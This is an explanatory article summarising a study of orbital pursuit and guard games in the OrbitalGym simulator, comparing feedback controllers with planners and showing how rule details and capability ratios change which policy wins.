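A ranking of policies may hold for only one version of a game. Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026) tested this in *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* using OrbitalGym, a simulator of spacecraft manoeuvring near each other. They asked when a better policy changes the winner and when the vehicles' capabilities already determine it.

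In Eddy and colleagues' pursuit game, the pursuer starts 300 metres from the evader and has 30 minutes to come within 10 metres. It can change its velocity by 0.1 metres per second every 10 seconds, and by 5 metres per second in total before its propellant runs out. The researchers varied two ratios of the evader's capability to the pursuer's. The thrust ratio compares their maximum acceleration, and the budget ratio compares their total possible change in velocity. The researchers combined nine thrust ratios with ten budget ratios and simulated 128 encounters in each of the 90 configurations, with the same starting conditions every time.

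The pursuers fell into two groups. Four feedback controllers calculated thrust from the current relative position and velocity using a fixed formula. Two MPPI planners used a ten-minute horizon, one modeling the evader as coasting and the other as fleeing. For each configuration, Eddy and colleagues compared the capture rates of the best policy from each group.

Against an evader that fled at full thrust, the choice between the groups changed the capture rate by at least ten percentage points in only 9 of the 90 configurations. Against five of the six evaders, the choice made that much difference in at most 15 configurations. With 512 new encounters per configuration, that maximum rose only to 17.

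The sixth evader is almost certainly the one that planned its escape assuming the pursuer would thrust straight at it. Eddy and colleagues give no count for this evader, but they report averages over 25 configurations. One of the feedback controllers caught it in 1 per cent of encounters, while the planner that expected it to flee caught it in 62 per cent. The finding that policy hardly matters therefore depends on the opponent.

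Propellant explains most of the results against the fleeing evader. Once both vehicles run out, the pursuer keeps closing in only if it has gained more speed than the evader. If both have unlimited propellant, the best pursuer catches every fleeing evader when the thrust ratio is below 1, and none when it is 1 or more. This resembles the rule for two runners on an open field.

### A guard and its target

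The choice of policy mattered much more when a guard had to protect a target. The attacker starts 1,000 metres from the target and wins by coming within 50 metres of it. The guard starts 200 metres from the target and wins by coming within 10 metres of the attacker, or if time runs out first.

Eddy and colleagues again tested 90 configurations. They compared the best planner with the best feedback controller against each of the four attackers that got through most often. Depending on the attacker, the planner's success rate in defending the target was at least ten percentage points higher in 56 to 74 configurations, and it was never lower by that much. Against one attacker that also planned ahead, with equal thrust and budgets on both sides, the best planner succeeded in 83 per cent of encounters, the best feedback controller in 1 per cent, and a guard that did nothing in none.

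Against an attacker using feedback control, two of the guard's feedback controllers aimed poorly and passed 35 to 40 metres away, too far for capture, even with unlimited propellant. A planner that predicted the attacker's approach to the target came within 9 metres. This difference appears only when the attacker is good enough. Two of the other attackers rarely reached the target even when the guard did nothing, so a benchmark that used only those attackers would show little difference between guard policies.

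### What a single configuration can hide

A study that reports only one configuration can find planning much better than feedback control, much worse, or about the same. With a thrust ratio of 1.1 and a budget ratio of 0.75, the best planner caught 77 per cent of fleeing evaders and the best feedback controller caught 13 per cent. With ratios of 0.75 and 0.9, a feedback controller caught every evader, while the planner that modelled the evader as fleeing caught 68 per cent. In 81 of the 90 configurations, planners and feedback controllers were within ten percentage points of each other.

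Small changes to the rules can have similar effects. The table shows capture rates for equal thrust and a budget ratio of 0.75. The rows for the capture radius and matched speed give the best policy in each group, and the other two compare one controller with one planner:

| Version of the game | Feedback control | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, exact positions known | about 30% | 84% |
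| Capture radius of 5 metres | 13% | about 84% |
| Capture radius of 50 metres | 84% | about 87% |
| Noisy position sensor | about 30% | 5% |
| Pursuer must also match the evader's speed to within 0.5 metres per second | at most 9% | at most 9% |

The time limit can also reverse a ranking. From 100 metres away, a controller that thrusts straight at the fleeing evader caught it in 62 per cent of encounters within 10 minutes, while three more sophisticated policies caught it in at most 24 per cent. Within 15 minutes, those three caught the evader in nearly every encounter, while the simple controller's capture rate was still 62 per cent. As in Simple Tag, the results also depend on how often the simulator checks for capture. When it checked only once every 10 seconds, the planners' capture rates fell by up to 69 percentage points because they passed the evader at high speed between checks.

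A win rate from one configuration is hard to interpret unless we know whether the game was close. If the players' capabilities already decide the winner, a poor policy can look excellent and a good one useless. If the game is close, a large gain may disappear when the sensor or the capture radius changes. The same concern applies to much of the research on learned spacecraft control. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that the reported advantages depend on the chosen baselines, conditions and measures, and that most of the evidence comes from simulation.

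Eddy and colleagues compared only a few policies and did not tune the planners for each configuration, so a small difference between the groups does not prove that no better policy exists. None of the policies was learned, and each side had a single vehicle, so the tests did not cover teamwork or communication. An evader that survived for 30 minutes counted as the winner, even if the pursuer would have caught it later. The study had no exact solution to compare with, so its maps show which of the tested policies won, but not how exploitable any of them is.
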